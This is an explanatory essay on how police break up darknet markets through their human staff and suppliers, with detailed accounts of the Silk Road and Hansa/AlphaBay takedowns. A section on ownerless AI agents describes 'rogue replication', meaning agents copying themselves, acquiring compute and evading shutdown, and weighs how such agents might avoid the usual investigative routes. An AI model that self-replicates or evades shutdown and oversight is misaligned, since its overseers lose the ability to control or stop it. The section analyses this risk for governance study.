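# Human helpers as the weak point of illicit online operations, and what that means for AI agents without owners

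## How illicit online operations depend on people

Illicit online operations are businesses and networks that break the law over the internet while hiding from the police. They include darknet markets, which are online marketplaces, usually for drugs, that people reach through software that hides the location of the server and its users. They also include phone networks that supply encrypted handsets to criminals, and botnets, which are networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Police forces have broken up many of these operations since the early 2000s, often by finding, arresting, recruiting or impersonating someone who ran or worked for the operation, and rarely by cracking the encryption.

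AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a task on their own, can now rent computing power and hold digital money. Several researchers expect that some will end up running with nobody in charge. If hidden services are usually brought down through the people involved, an agent with no owner might have the same weakness. That depends largely on what people in these operations do day to day and how much each of them knows.

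### The people in an operation

An illicit operation relies on human intermediaries to do what it cannot do itself, such as moving goods, holding accounts, running servers or answering users. The operator at the centre sets the rules, holds the administrator's passwords and, on a market, takes a cut of each sale. An operator in custody can give investigators the server, the funds, the user database and the staff's payment records.

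The staff do tedious work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, sites that knock a target offline for a fee, and on an archive of more than 70 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep. Forum moderators approve posts, deal with abuse reports and ban spammers, often for about $20 a month or for nothing. A moderator may know colleagues only by nickname, but has a working login, reads users' complaints and knows how the operator writes, which is enough for a police officer to take the moderator's place.

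Server managers are harder to replace. They rent and maintain the machines, and move the site when a hosting company drops it. Collier and colleagues report a shortage of competent people willing to do the job. When a server manager leaves, a booter can quickly lose its reputation and its customers. Some leave without police intervention. One booter provider lost all motivation after almost a year and walked away.

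Besides their staff, illicit online operations depend on hosting providers, the companies or people that own the physical machines. A provider knows who paid and where the server's administrator connects from, and can copy the disk if a court orders it. Some providers specialise in customers whom ordinary companies would refuse. *Organised Crime Online* (2025), by the European Union's police agency, Europol, lists criminal hosting among the services that make up a "crime-as-a-service" economy, alongside proxy providers, which relay a customer's traffic to disguise its origin. Buying services saves effort but creates witnesses. One booter provider told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his attack capacity came from other sites, and that if the police troubled him, "I just send the cops to them".

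Money handlers turn the proceeds into something the organisers can spend. Many are money mules, people who let funds pass through their own bank accounts. *The Grandparent Scam* (2024), a study of fraud against the elderly, describes "human layering", in which organisers put mules, who often do not know they are helping with a crime, between themselves and the police. *Laundering Money Online* (2013) explains that investigators who trace the money reach the mule and not the organiser. A mule can still reveal who made the job offer and where the money went next. How far up that leads depends on compartmentalisation, which means arranging work so that each participant knows only what their own task requires. If the work is well compartmentalised, the organiser loses a bank account when a mule is arrested, and perhaps nothing else.

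Physical goods add three more roles. The courier knows the pickup and drop-off points and must go to both in person, where police can watch. The seller keeps stock, which is itself evidence, and handles buyers' names and addresses. The customer knows least about the organisation but must give a delivery address to a stranger, and any customer may be a police officer making a test purchase.

People in all these positions get caught. Motherboard's *This Researcher Is Tallying Arrests from Dark Web Markets* describes a public database of known arrests compiled by Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher. He sorted them by whether the person was a buyer, a seller, a staff member or a site operator. Branwen worked from press reports and court documents, so the list would tend to miss anyone who agreed to help the police before a case became public.

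A botnet comes closer than any other older kind of illicit operation to running without staff. It needs no couriers or stock because it runs on other people's computers. But someone still has to maintain the command server, which sends the operators' instructions to the infected machines, and infect new machines as owners clean up the old ones.

### What the software hides and what it leaves exposed

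Tor is free software that sends a connection through a chain of relays run by volunteers, using layers of encryption so that each relay has the addresses of only the machines directly before and after it. A website can also be hosted inside the network, so that visitors and the server can connect without revealing their internet addresses to each other. Tor hides where people are but not what they tell each other. It also cannot protect a server whose faulty settings reveal its real address, or a user who signs in under an old nickname. An observer who controls enough of the relays can sometimes match traffic at the two ends of the chain.

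Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to each other without a bank. Bitcoin, the oldest, records every payment in a public ledger that anyone can read, even years later. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, and anyone can create an address, which is a string of characters, without showing identification. But an investigator who links an address to a person can follow the payments into and out of it. Investigators often make this link through an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and that in many countries must check its customers' identities. Some currencies and mixing services make payments harder to trace, but most landlords and shops still want ordinary money, which usually requires an account in somebody's name.

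Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but it doesn't protect the message once the recipient has opened it. A drug seller has to read the buyer's address to post the parcel, and can then keep the address, lose it or hand it to the police. Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts*, on two darknet markets that police closed in 2017, argues that the features that made shopping easy for beginners also made them easy to find. Neither site required all its users to set up their own encryption keys. A user who lets the site encrypt messages has to trust whoever controls the site at the time.

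Records that other people keep can also expose sellers. In May 2019 a German-led group of police forces took down Wall Street Market, then the second largest market on the dark web, and used its data to identify the people behind its accounts. Security Magazine reports that the operation that followed, DisrupTor, led to the arrest of 179 sellers across Europe and the United States and the seizure of about 500 kilograms of drugs. Those sellers may have made no new mistake, since the records of their past dealings were on a machine that someone else maintained.

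### Five ways in

Investigators have used five main routes into such operations, often several in the same case.

An identity mistake connects a pseudonym to a real person. To avoid one, people have to maintain operational security every day for years, meaning the habits that keep their identity, location and plans from investigators. Things they did before they had anything to hide can also expose them. The founder of the drug market Silk Road, for instance, left an email address containing his own name in an early forum post. Investigators can find such mistakes because much of what people post stays online.

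To gain cooperation from inside a criminal group, police first arrest whoever they can reach, sometimes on a minor charge. A suspect facing prison may become an informant, a member of the group who secretly gives the police information or access, often in return for leniency. The other members trust the informant, and police can't get that trust with a search warrant. The suspect must have something to fear and something to trade, so a well-connected administrator is more useful to the police than a mule.

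An undercover insider is a police officer who joins under a false name and works up to a position of responsibility. Anonymous groups have trouble keeping these officers out because their members never meet and cannot check a newcomer's background. The rule against asking personal questions also protects the officer. The shortage of willing server managers that Collier and colleagues describe helps the officer too, because groups find it hard to turn away a volunteer who will do dull work reliably.

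In a covert takeover, the police seize control of a service and keep running it as if nothing had changed. They usually have to use one of the other methods first, such as arresting an operator or getting a hosting provider's help. They can then record messages, addresses and passwords until users become suspicious. Even careful users are at risk, because they have no reason to treat the site differently than before.

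A purely technical seizure takes away an operation's machines, web addresses or control channels, and doesn't depend on anyone inside slipping up, talking or trusting the wrong person. Police may still need a court order and a company's cooperation, but the company is often an ordinary business with no part in the crime. But the operators stay free and keep their skills and contacts, so they can rebuild.

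How much all this achieves is debatable. Europol reports that markets and ransomware groups now splinter and don't last as long. In *IOCTA 2026*, a summary of the agency's April 2026 threat assessment, Riehle also describes dark web markets as increasingly fragmented and criminals as turning to more resilient and anonymous methods. This looks like a partial success, since a market that lasts only months has less time to win customers. But fragmentation also means that each arrest exposes a smaller part of the trade.

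### AI agents without owners

An ownerless AI agent is an AI system that acts and acquires resources with no person or organisation directing it or answerable for it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's principal, on whose authority it acts, from its owner, who keeps it running and can stop it. On that account, an agent may have no principal and take instructions from nobody, yet still have an owner who pays for its server and whom the police could question.

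An agent could lose its owner by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents whose principal dies, loses the digital keys that control them, or belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. The payment records don't show when this happens. The agent keeps running and making payments from its wallet, while its behaviour may move away from anything the principal wanted. The paper observes that the available tools for governing agents, such as identifiers, oversight duties and liability, all depend on having a principal who can be found.

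An agent can also end up without an owner by escaping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so that its copies outlast the task an organisation set it. Investigators might still trace the copies' actions to that organisation, and a court might hold it liable. But nobody there oversees the copies any longer, and arresting its staff would not stop them.

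*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) groups agents whose owners have died with agents whose owners deliberately hide behind decentralised networks or anonymous companies. The two cases may look alike in liability law, since victims cannot find anyone to sue in either. But they are quite different for the police, who can still use all five methods against a hidden owner, because that owner is still a person with a past and something to fear.

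### Two rival claims

The first claim is that ownerless agents can be removed because they depend on people. Software has no body or legal identity, so an agent that needs a parcel moved, a broken machine replaced or a bank account opened must go through a person, whom the police can find, question or impersonate. A stranger hired for one job has little reason to protect the employer. Company law adds to the dependence. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) concludes that a hypothetical "Orphan AI" could not set up a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee its management, though it allows that a partnership or a limited liability company without human members might be possible in theory. Governments could add further restrictions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register in which each agent must be traceable to a legal person. An agent cut off from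 its principal would lose its authority once its credential expired or it had gone too long without reporting back, and every checkpoint in the scheme would then refuse it. The scheme is only a proposal, and it would bind only those who took part. Still, an agent that respectable people refuse to deal with has to rely on disreputable ones, whom police already know how to persuade to cooperate.

The opposing claim is that agents can escape these methods by reducing human contact. An agent has no childhood nickname to reuse and no prison sentence to bargain down, and it can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing anyone a passport. It could also do much of the staff's work. Collier and colleagues explain that the tedious work of running criminal services had generally not been automated because many of the groups lacked the technical skill. That would be much less of an obstacle for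 a capable AI system, which also would not quit out of boredom. If an agent had copies on many machines, seizing one server would do little to stop it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which publicly available models did both, and warns of a spreading population of agents with "no single off switch". If an agent does hire someone, that person may have no operator to betray, only an account that has stopped replying. The claim is strongest for agents that operate entirely on computers and weakest for any that need goods moved or ordinary money spent. Even an agent that operates entirely on computers must run on somebody's hardware, so it remains open to technical seizure, and by avoiding people it gives up whatever it could have gained by dealing with them.

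## Silk Road: how its operator was identified and arrested

Silk Road was the first large darknet market, and the case against its operator drew on most of the five routes into such operations. Ross Ulbricht, who had recently completed a master's degree in materials science, opened the site in early 2011 and at first stocked it with hallucinogenic mushrooms he had grown. By 2013 it had 3,877 seller accounts and 146,946 buyer accounts, according to PBS's *The web's biggest illegal drug marketplace is shut down by the FBI*. Sellers also dealt in false documents and hacking software, but drugs alone brought in about $183 million, according to the government's figure in the federal appeal judgment, *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017).

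In January 2012 Ulbricht began calling himself Dread Pirate Roberts, after a character in *The Princess Bride* whose name passes from one pirate to the next. Undercover agents chatted with Dread Pirate Roberts for more than a year before anyone worked out who he was.

Several agencies were looking for Ulbricht, and each had only part of the evidence. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a Homeland Security agent in Chicago, started with drug parcels that customs officers had intercepted at O'Hare airport. A task force worked from Baltimore, and an FBI cyber squad and a tax agent worked from New York. The Baltimore investigators looked into two wrong suspects, Anand Athavale and Mark Karpeles, before dropping both. Der-Yeghiayan had also suspected Karpeles, who ran the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, because Karpeles's hosting company had registered some web domains for Ulbricht.

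### Curtis Green and the agents who stole from the site

The Baltimore task force went after the site's biggest sellers and its staff. According to Wired's *How the Feds Took Down the Silk Road Drug Wonderland*, the task force arrested a heroin seller, Jacob George, in January 2012 and held back the charges until after Ulbricht's arrest so that nobody on the site would learn George had been caught. The many shipping records and messages in George's account led the agents to other sellers.

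From April 2012 Carl Force, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent on the task force, built a relationship with Dread Pirate Roberts while posing as a drug dealer called Nob. In December 2012 Force said he had cocaine to sell in bulk. Ulbricht referred him to a staff member, Curtis Green, who was to find a buyer. The delivery address for the kilo sold was Green's own home in Utah. Green, a 47-year-old grandfather, had been on salary for about two months, answering customers' questions. Agents raided his house on 17 January 2013, and his login let them read users' private messages and see the details of sales.

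They soon lost much of the benefit because a colleague robbed the site. Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent on the task force, used Green's login to reset sellers' passwords and moved about 20,000 bitcoin, then worth some $350,000, into his own wallet. The US Department of Justice's *Former Secret Service Agent Sentenced To 71 Months’ Imprisonment* describes what followed. Ulbricht saw that the thefts came through Green's account, cancelled Green's access and hired Nob to kill him. The task force staged Green's torture and death and sent Ulbricht photographs, and he paid $80,000. Bridges, who had tried to blame Green for the theft, later sold the bitcoin for $820,000. Days after withdrawing his money from the Mt. Gox exchange, he swore a statement supporting a warrant to seize its assets.

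Force was stealing too. As Nob, he sold Ulbricht false identity documents and supposed inside information with his superiors' approval, but kept the payments without it. Under another name, French Maid, he sold Ulbricht information about the investigation for about $100,000 in bitcoin without his colleagues' knowledge. The US Department of Justice's *Former DEA Agent Sentenced for Extortion, Money Laundering and Obstruction* summarises the plea in which he admitted this. Using a third account, also secret, he demanded $250,000 for not exposing Dread Pirate Roberts as Anand Athavale. The name was wrong, and Ulbricht dismissed the threat as "bogus".

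There may have been another leak. Ormsby's *Some interesting titbits to come out of the latest Silk Road* describes an account that warned Ulbricht in the summer of 2013 that someone called Mr Wonderful was offering his staff cash to turn on him. Mr Wonderful was a Homeland Security agent. Ulbricht's lawyers insist that neither Force nor Bridges wrote the warning, which would mean that a third official was selling secrets. It is hard to say how much any of the leaks helped Ulbricht, since he kept trusting a staff account, which an agent controlled, until the afternoon of his arrest.

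The thefts were possible because a moderator's login gives control over other people's money as well as their messages, and because an officer who works under a pseudonym can adopt a second one without his supervisors knowing. Force went to prison for 78 months and Bridges for 71. The judge said Bridges's conduct might have got a witness killed.

### A name in an old forum post

Gary Alford, an agent of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, joined the investigation in March 2013, according to testimony reported in CIO's *Simple Google search outed alleged Silk Road founder* (2015). Customers don't come across a new shop on Tor by chance, so its owner has to tell people about it somewhere on the ordinary internet. Over the last weekend of May 2013, Alford therefore used Google's date filter to look for the earliest mention of Silk Road he could find.

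The search turned up a user called "altoid", who had joined a bitcoin forum discussion on 29 January 2011 about whether an anonymous heroin shop could work. *Think you know Silk Road?* (Ormsby, 2023) quotes the post: "Has anyone seen Silk Road yet? It's kind of like an anonymous amazon.com." Altoid had posted a similar notice on a forum for mushroom growers. Almost nobody could have known of the site at that point, so altoid was probably its founder or somebody close to him.

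Altoid posted on the same bitcoin forum again on 11 October 2011, advertising for an "IT pro" to join a start-up. He told applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ulbricht's first name and surname. According to Business Insider's *How an IRS agent discovered the identity of the Silk Road kingpin*, he later deleted the post, but another user had already quoted it in a reply that he could not delete. Alford testified at a hearing covered by Courthouse News that the advertisement also let him obtain a warrant for the emails in the Gmail account.

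Alford had Ulbricht's name by early June and entered it in a Drug Enforcement Administration database of suspects, but nothing happened for three months. emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions about Silk Road* treats the delay as a reason to doubt the official story, since the entry ought to have alerted the other teams. A more ordinary explanation is that the evidence was weak. In CBS News' *Inside the FBI takedown of the mastermind behind website offering drugs*, Alford says that colleagues found his discovery interesting but not compelling. It showed that Ulbricht had mentioned a website early and later advertised a job, but nothing yet connected him to Dread Pirate Roberts.

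Ulbricht had made another mistake on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In March 2012 he opened an account there in his own name, with his Gmail address, and asked how a script written in PHP, a common web programming language, could connect to a site hidden on Tor. Within a minute he changed the user name from "Ross Ulbricht" to "frosty", which left both names in the account's records. Some weeks later he replaced the email address with an invented one at frosty.com. *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a summary of the criminal complaint that gives these times to the minute.

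### The server, the parcel and the moderator

In early June 2013, the FBI's New York squad found the internet address of Silk Road's server, which was in a data centre in Iceland. How it did so is still disputed. Police in Reykjavik obtained an Icelandic court order and copied the server's contents on 23 July while the site kept running. They gave the FBI the copy about six days later, according to the *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (2014), a sworn statement by the agent who led the FBI's case.

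The copy held sales records, private messages and the site's code, which contained the addresses of backup servers. It narrowed the search for the operator, although it did not contain his name. One script included code identical to some in the Stack Overflow discussion. The server also held a digital key, labeled "frosty@frosty", that let one particular computer log in as administrator. The logs showed that someone had managed the site from an internet café in San Francisco, about 500 feet from where Ulbricht was staying, according to Krebs on Security (2013).

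That same July, customs officers not involved in the case opened a parcel from Canada and found nine false identity cards with different names but photographs of the same man. Agents took the cards to the address on the parcel, where the man in the photographs gave his name as Ross Ulbricht. He said he knew nothing about the cards but had heard of a website called Silk Road where people could buy such things. The agent who questioned him had never heard of the site but wrote a careful report.

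Meanwhile, Der-Yeghiayan was infiltrating Silk Road's staff. Agents had arrested a seller called Nomad Bloodbath, popular for his home-made plastic skulls, and taken over his account. Der-Yeghiayan noticed that administrators who ignored strangers talked freely to Nomad Bloodbath. One of them, a moderator called Scout, considered him a friend. Using the account, Der-Yeghiayan offered her a free skull, and she gave him her home address. She agreed to cooperate during the visit that followed, according to The Register's *I helped catch Silk Road boss Ross Ulbricht*, a report of a talk Der-Yeghiayan gave.

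Ulbricht then offered to promote Scout to administrator at $1,000 a week. The new account, under the name Cirrus, went straight to Der-Yeghiayan, a federal agent, along with access to a private chat between Ulbricht and his employees. To pass as Scout, Der-Yeghiayan read more than 3,000 of her chats and learned her slang, her punctuation and her habit of putting "NOT" in capitals, because he would have no time to look anything up in a live conversation. Whenever he and Ulbricht chatted, a badly configured program on Ulbricht's computer also revealed that the computer's clock was set to Pacific time.

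These leads came together in September. According to Courthouse News, Der-Yeghiayan testified at the trial that Alford told him around September 10 that Ulbricht looked like a good match. Alford had visited the FBI's office, noticed that the arrows on its board of leads pointed to San Francisco, and remembered that Ulbricht lived there. He searched for Ulbricht's name again and found the new report on the identity cards. On a conference call with the other agencies, he mentioned that Ulbricht had once called himself "frosty". An FBI agent asked whether he was sure, because that was the name on the server.

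The FBI then obtained five court orders that let it record when Ulbricht's home router and computers were online and which addresses they contacted, though not what he wrote. For several days agents compared these times with the times Dread Pirate Roberts was active, and found that they matched.

### The library

The agents wanted Ulbricht's laptop, switched on and unlocked, as much as they wanted him. They expected that he had encrypted the disk and that closing the lid would lock them out of it. The FBI first planned to send an armed team into his home. Der-Yeghiayan and Tarbell objected that Ulbricht lived on an upper floor behind a metal gate and would have time to shut or smash the laptop.

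On 1 October 2013 agents followed him instead. He found no free seat in a café, so he went next door to the Glen Park branch library and sat in the science fiction section. At about 3:08 pm, according to Vice, Dread Pirate Roberts appeared in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, on a bench across the street, wrote to him as Cirrus and asked him to look at a message that users had flagged. He chose this task because Ulbricht could do it only by logging in to the market as its administrator. When Ulbricht asked which post he meant, Der-Yeghiayan knew that Ulbricht was on the right page and gave the signal.

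A man and a woman behind Ulbricht began a loud quarrel. He turned to look, and the agents took the open laptop and passed it to Thomas Kiernan, an FBI computer specialist, who pressed a key now and then to keep it awake. *Sunk* (2015) recounts Kiernan's later testimony that the laptop "would have turned into a brick" if it had gone to sleep. The agents had also brought the right power cable, having found the laptop's model in Ulbricht's Amazon orders. The screen showed the chat with Cirrus and a page called "Mastermind", which only Dread Pirate Roberts could open.

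The most damaging item on Ulbricht's laptop was probably the private key that Dread Pirate Roberts had used to sign his announcements. Anyone could check those signatures against a matching public key, which had stayed the same for as long as he ran the site. The laptop also held thousands of pages of chats with staff, a journal in which Ulbricht described creating and owning Silk Road, accounts of its costs and profits, a list of its servers, a copy of its database, and the instructions that Dread Pirate Roberts had sent to Cirrus for joining the staff chat.

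The agents also seized about $18 million in bitcoin from a wallet on the laptop. An analyst used bitcoin's public ledger to trace about 89% of it to Silk Road's servers in Iceland.

### The argument over the server

Before the trial, Ulbricht's lawyers asked the court to throw out nearly all of this evidence. They argued that most of it resulted from the search of the server in Iceland, and that if the FBI had found that server illegally, everything obtained afterward was tainted.

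The government replied with a statement from Tarbell, who said that he and a colleague had typed entries into Silk Road's public login page and examined the data that came back. Most of it appeared to come from Tor relays, as expected, but some carried an address that belonged to no known relay. He typed that address into an ordinary browser and saw Silk Road's CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that visitors must copy to prove they are human. He concluded that the login page was leaking the server's real address because Ulbricht had set up the page badly.

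Horowitz (2014), one of the defence lawyers, called this implausible in *Declaration of Joshua J Horowitz*. Silk Road ran on two machines, one of which received visitors and passed their requests to the other. The settings file on the Icelandic machine allowed connections only from that machine and its partner, so an outsider with an ordinary browser could not have seen the CAPTCHA. The FBI had kept no recording of the data Tarbell examined. It could produce only 19 lines from the server's log for 11 June, which showed a visitor opening the login page of phpMyAdmin, a common database program. Horowitz counted 3,348 outside connections among some 168 million lines of log, and none had reached the market. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, came to the same view in Krebs on Security (2014) and asked how the FBI had known to visit that address.

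Some evidence also supports Tarbell's account. Ulbricht recorded in his work log that servers had leaked their addresses in March and May 2013, and on 26 May he noted that he had exposed the forum's address twice. IBTimes UK reported that a Reddit user had warned of one such leak in March, but it also quoted a researcher who had tried and failed to reproduce Tarbell's result.

The dates weaken the defence's best argument. The settings file was last changed on 6 or 7 June, but WIRED's *The Untold Story of Silk Road Part 2* puts Tarbell's discovery on 5 June, when the settings may have been different. Horowitz acknowledged that the defence had no earlier version of the file. However, if the 5 June date is right, the log lines from 11 June record a later visit, and the FBI has no record of the discovery itself. On this evidence, I think Silk Road probably leaked its address in some way, but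 it remains unproven that the leak happened as Tarbell described.

There are other explanations for how the server was found, including secret help from an intelligence agency. According to The Register's report of Der-Yeghiayan's talk, investigators located it through Scout's access, but this contradicts Tarbell's sworn account. The FBI had also asked Iceland about a different machine in the same data centre in February 2013, but Tarbell denied that this had led to the Silk Road server.

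The government also argued that even if the FBI had hacked into the server, it would not have needed a warrant because the machine was abroad. Emptywheel's *A remarkable date for the virgin birth of the Silk Road investigation* (2014) examines this argument, which the court never had to decide. In *Opinion & Order* (Forrest, 2014), the trial judge refused the defence's request, reasoning that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches belongs to persons and that Ulbricht had never said the server was his. He could have said so in a statement that prosecutors could have used to challenge him if he testified, but not to prove his guilt. He declined, even after the judge gave him a last chance, so Tarbell was never questioned in court about how he found the server.

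### Trial, sentence and pardon

At the trial in early 2015, Ulbricht's lawyers admitted that he had created Silk Road but claimed that he had sold it in 2011 and that the real Dread Pirate Roberts had lured him back at the end to take the blame. A friend who had helped with the programming testified that Ulbricht told him of a sale. The prosecutors answered with a chat from December 2011 in which Ulbricht wrote that two people knew of his role, but "they think I sold the site and got out". The unchanged signing key made the story even harder to believe. The jury took about three and a half hours to convict him on all seven counts.

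The thefts in Baltimore had complicated the prosecution. A secret inquiry into Force was still going on, so the judge kept his misconduct out of the trial, and the defence learned about Bridges only afterwards. The defence raised both issues on appeal. The prosecutors also left out the plot to kill Green, which Lynch presumed was because Force had handled that evidence.

Prosecutors did present evidence that Ulbricht had ordered five other killings, of a blackmailer and four of the blackmailer's supposed associates. He paid $650,000 in bitcoin for them. No evidence has emerged that anyone died, and the government's theory was that the supposed killer had cheated him. Anonymity had let an agent pass as Cirrus, and it also kept Ulbricht from checking whom he was paying or what he was paying for.

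In May 2015 the judge sentenced him to life in prison without parole. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in May 2017. President Donald Trump granted him a full pardon in January 2025, after he had spent more than eleven years in custody.

### What the case could have done without

Investigators got Ulbricht's name through his own mistakes, and they needed at least one of those mistakes but not all of them. grugq (2013), a writer on operational security, traces two separate chains of evidence from the site to Ulbricht. One ran from the first advertisements through altoid to the Gmail address. The other ran from the server's login key through "frosty" to the Stack Overflow account. If Alford had never made his search, the FBI could still have looked for the source of the script on the server and asked Stack Overflow who had posted it. Without either chain, the FBI would have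 had only a café, a time zone and a nickname. grugq attributes most of the mistakes to the way the venture grew, since Ulbricht made them while he was inexperienced and would have avoided them later, as Dread Pirate Roberts.

Ulbricht was only a name of interest until the technical work on the server made him a suspect. Alford's evidence showed only that Ulbricht had known about Silk Road early. Investigators needed the server to match him with "frosty", and Forrest records that the government relied largely on what it learned there to get its later warrants and orders. They might have managed without the server by comparing Ulbricht's hours online with those of Dread Pirate Roberts, but they would have had a weaker case to put to a judge.

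Apart from the time-zone clue, Scout's cooperation did little to identify Ulbricht. It mattered on the afternoon of the arrest, when the agents could see a man typing in a library but needed someone Ulbricht trusted to get him to open the administrator's page when they chose. With luck, they might have seized the laptop unlocked anyway. If it had been locked, they would still have had the server, the emails and some copies of documents on drives at his home, but perhaps not the key that tied him to every announcement since 2012.

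Green's arrest was the step the investigation needed least. It gave the Baltimore task force access to the site's private messages, but the New York investigators identified Ulbricht by other means. The thefts that followed the arrest ended that access, nearly exposed a cooperating witness to a real killer, and sent two federal agents to prison.

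## Hansa: a market secretly run by the police

After Silk Road closed in 2013, its buyers and sellers moved to other darknet markets. Police shut several more sites over the next few years, with much the same result. In 2017 they tried a covert takeover instead. German police arrested the two administrators of Hansa, then Europe's largest darknet market. Dutch officers took over the men's accounts and ran the site for nearly a month, recording what its users did. Meanwhile, American investigators closed AlphaBay, a much larger market, and thousands of its users moved to Hansa. The joint effort was called Operation Bayonet.

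Much of the story comes from two of the Dutch officers involved, whom WIRED interviewed for *Operation Bayonet*. American and German authorities did not answer the magazine's questions, so parts of the account have no independent confirmation.

### Two names in a chat log

The investigation began in autumn 2016, when the security company Bitdefender told Dutch police that it had found what looked like a Hansa server in a Dutch data centre. The administrators apparently used this server to test new features, and it was exposed to the ordinary internet, while Tor hid the server that ran the live market. Bitdefender has never explained how it found the address. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3*, an extract from a 2022 book on cryptocurrency investigations, reports that Dutch police tapped the server's connections and discovered five more servers, one in the Netherlands and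 four in Germany.

The six machines held Hansa's source code, its record of every transaction and the private keys the administrators used to sign their messages. Users appeared only under pseudonyms, and Tor had hidden where they connected from. But one server also held a log of 17,000 chat messages between the administrators, who called themselves HL and RonSwanson. In some messages they used each other's full names, and one man gave his home address. The two men were 30 and 31 and lived in Siegen and Cologne.

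Police could have arrested both administrators at that point and closed the market. Nils Andersen-Roed, a member of the Dutch police's dark web team, joked to a colleague that with the signing keys they could pretend to be the administrators, and he and the colleague soon began to consider the idea seriously. If police secretly ran a market, they could identify its users, and afterwards nobody would be sure whether an administrator was a police officer. By chance, German police were already investigating the administrators over a site that sold pirated e-books, so arresting them for book piracy would remove them without alarming anyone on Hansa.

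The administrators then seem to have noticed that someone had got into their servers, and they moved Hansa to a location the police did not know. The police searched for it for months. In April 2017 they traced bitcoin payments mentioned in the chat log to BitPay, a company that lets people spend bitcoin at ordinary businesses. BitPay had an office in the Netherlands, and in response to a legal demand it told police that the money had gone to a hosting provider in Lithuania.

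Dutch officers flew to Vilnius to explain their plan. The Lithuanian police were "literally flabbergasted", according to Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, but they agreed to help.

### How Alexandre Cazes gave himself away

The FBI estimated that AlphaBay was about ten times the size of Silk Road. One of its staff claimed it had more than 200,000 users and 40,000 sellers, according to DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017). Yet only eight to ten people worked for it, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, was a 25-year-old Canadian who lived in Bangkok and went by Alpha02 and Admin on the site.

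*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) summarises the official account, in which AlphaBay's forum software leaked Cazes's Hotmail address. The address included the name "Alex" and the number 91. Cazes had also used some of his AlphaBay identifiers on other websites, which led investigators to his real name.

Once they had the name, they could demand records from banks, exchanges and email companies. His PayPal account showed that he subscribed to a forum for self-described pick-up artists, where he had written well over a thousand posts as "Rawmeo". He never mentioned AlphaBay there, and he was careful to hide his affairs from his wife, using a second home, false identity cards and separate phone numbers. He boasted that "there's no way that my two lives can be linked together". But the forum showed when each member was online,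 so Jen Sanchez, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent in Bangkok, could tell when he was logged in. She could also compare his posts with what the officers following him had seen the day before.

In a thread about operating systems, Cazes wrote that his laptop encrypted its whole disk whenever he closed the lid. As with Ulbricht, the investigators would have to seize the machine while he was using it, but Cazes seemed to log in to AlphaBay only from home.

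Cazes was not discreet about his money, though anyone would have had trouble hiding that much. He owned his house under his own name (The Register, 2017) and drove a Lamborghini. Thai police intercepted his mailed application for Cypriot citizenship and found a detailed list of his finances in it. In May 2017 a prosecutor showed colleagues a chart connecting Cazes to Alpha02 through bitcoin transactions, ordinary payments, user names and email addresses. Prosecutors charged him on 1 June.

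That same May, the American team had presented its plans at Europol's headquarters in The Hague, and the Dutch police had proposed combining the two cases. The Dutch police would take over Hansa first. The Americans would then close AlphaBay without announcing it, so that its users would look for another market and many would choose Hansa.

### Twenty-seven days in control

On 20 June German police raided both administrators' homes, timing the raids to catch them at their keyboards, and seized their computers with the disks unencrypted. At the Germans' signal, Dutch police began copying Hansa from Lithuania to servers in the Netherlands, which took three days. They wanted to avoid interrupting the site, and neither its users nor its staff appear to have noticed the move. The police say they controlled Hansa for 27 days, apparently counting from the end of the copying to the closure on 20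 July.

Under questioning, the two men handed over their logins, including those for the program they used to chat with Hansa's four moderators. The police already had the signing keys, but the moderators were used to chatting with the real administrators and might have noticed a change. So a team of officers studied the old conversations and took turns impersonating the two men. The moderators kept the site running without knowing they were working for the police. When they passed on a dispute between a buyer and a seller, the officers settled it more efficiently than the administrators had. "The quality really went up," Gert Ras, head of the Dutch high-tech crime unit, told WIRED.

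The officers then changed the site's code to record each password as the user typed it. Hansa had previously stored passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. A recorded password might also open the user's accounts on other markets.

The police also copied users' messages. Hansa offered to encrypt messages automatically with PGP, a widely used encryption program. This happened on Hansa's server, where the police saved a copy of the text before it was encrypted. Many of these messages contained buyers' home addresses. Buyers who had encrypted their messages on their own computers gave away much less.

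The police used sellers' photographs to locate them. A digital photograph often contains hidden data about where it was taken. Hansa normally deleted this data when a seller uploaded a picture, but the police kept a copy of each picture with the data intact. They later staged a server fault that wiped every photograph from the site, so sellers had to upload them again. The new uploads alone gave the police the locations of more than 50 dealers.

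Hansa also gave sellers a backup file to recover their bitcoin if the site disappeared. The police replaced this plain text file with a spreadsheet that contacted a web address when opened, which revealed the internet addresses of 64 sellers.

The officers also disabled Hansa's multisignature payments, which required more than one party to approve a transfer so that neither the administrators nor the police could simply take the funds. They eventually seized 1,200 bitcoin, worth about $12 million in early 2018.

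### The arrivals from AlphaBay

On 5 July investigators caused an outage on AlphaBay, and Cazes logged in as its administrator to restart the server. Officers then crashed a car into his front gate to draw him outside, according to CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin*. They found his laptop open in the bedroom, with the site's passwords in text files. Cazes died in a Thai cell a week later, apparently by suicide.

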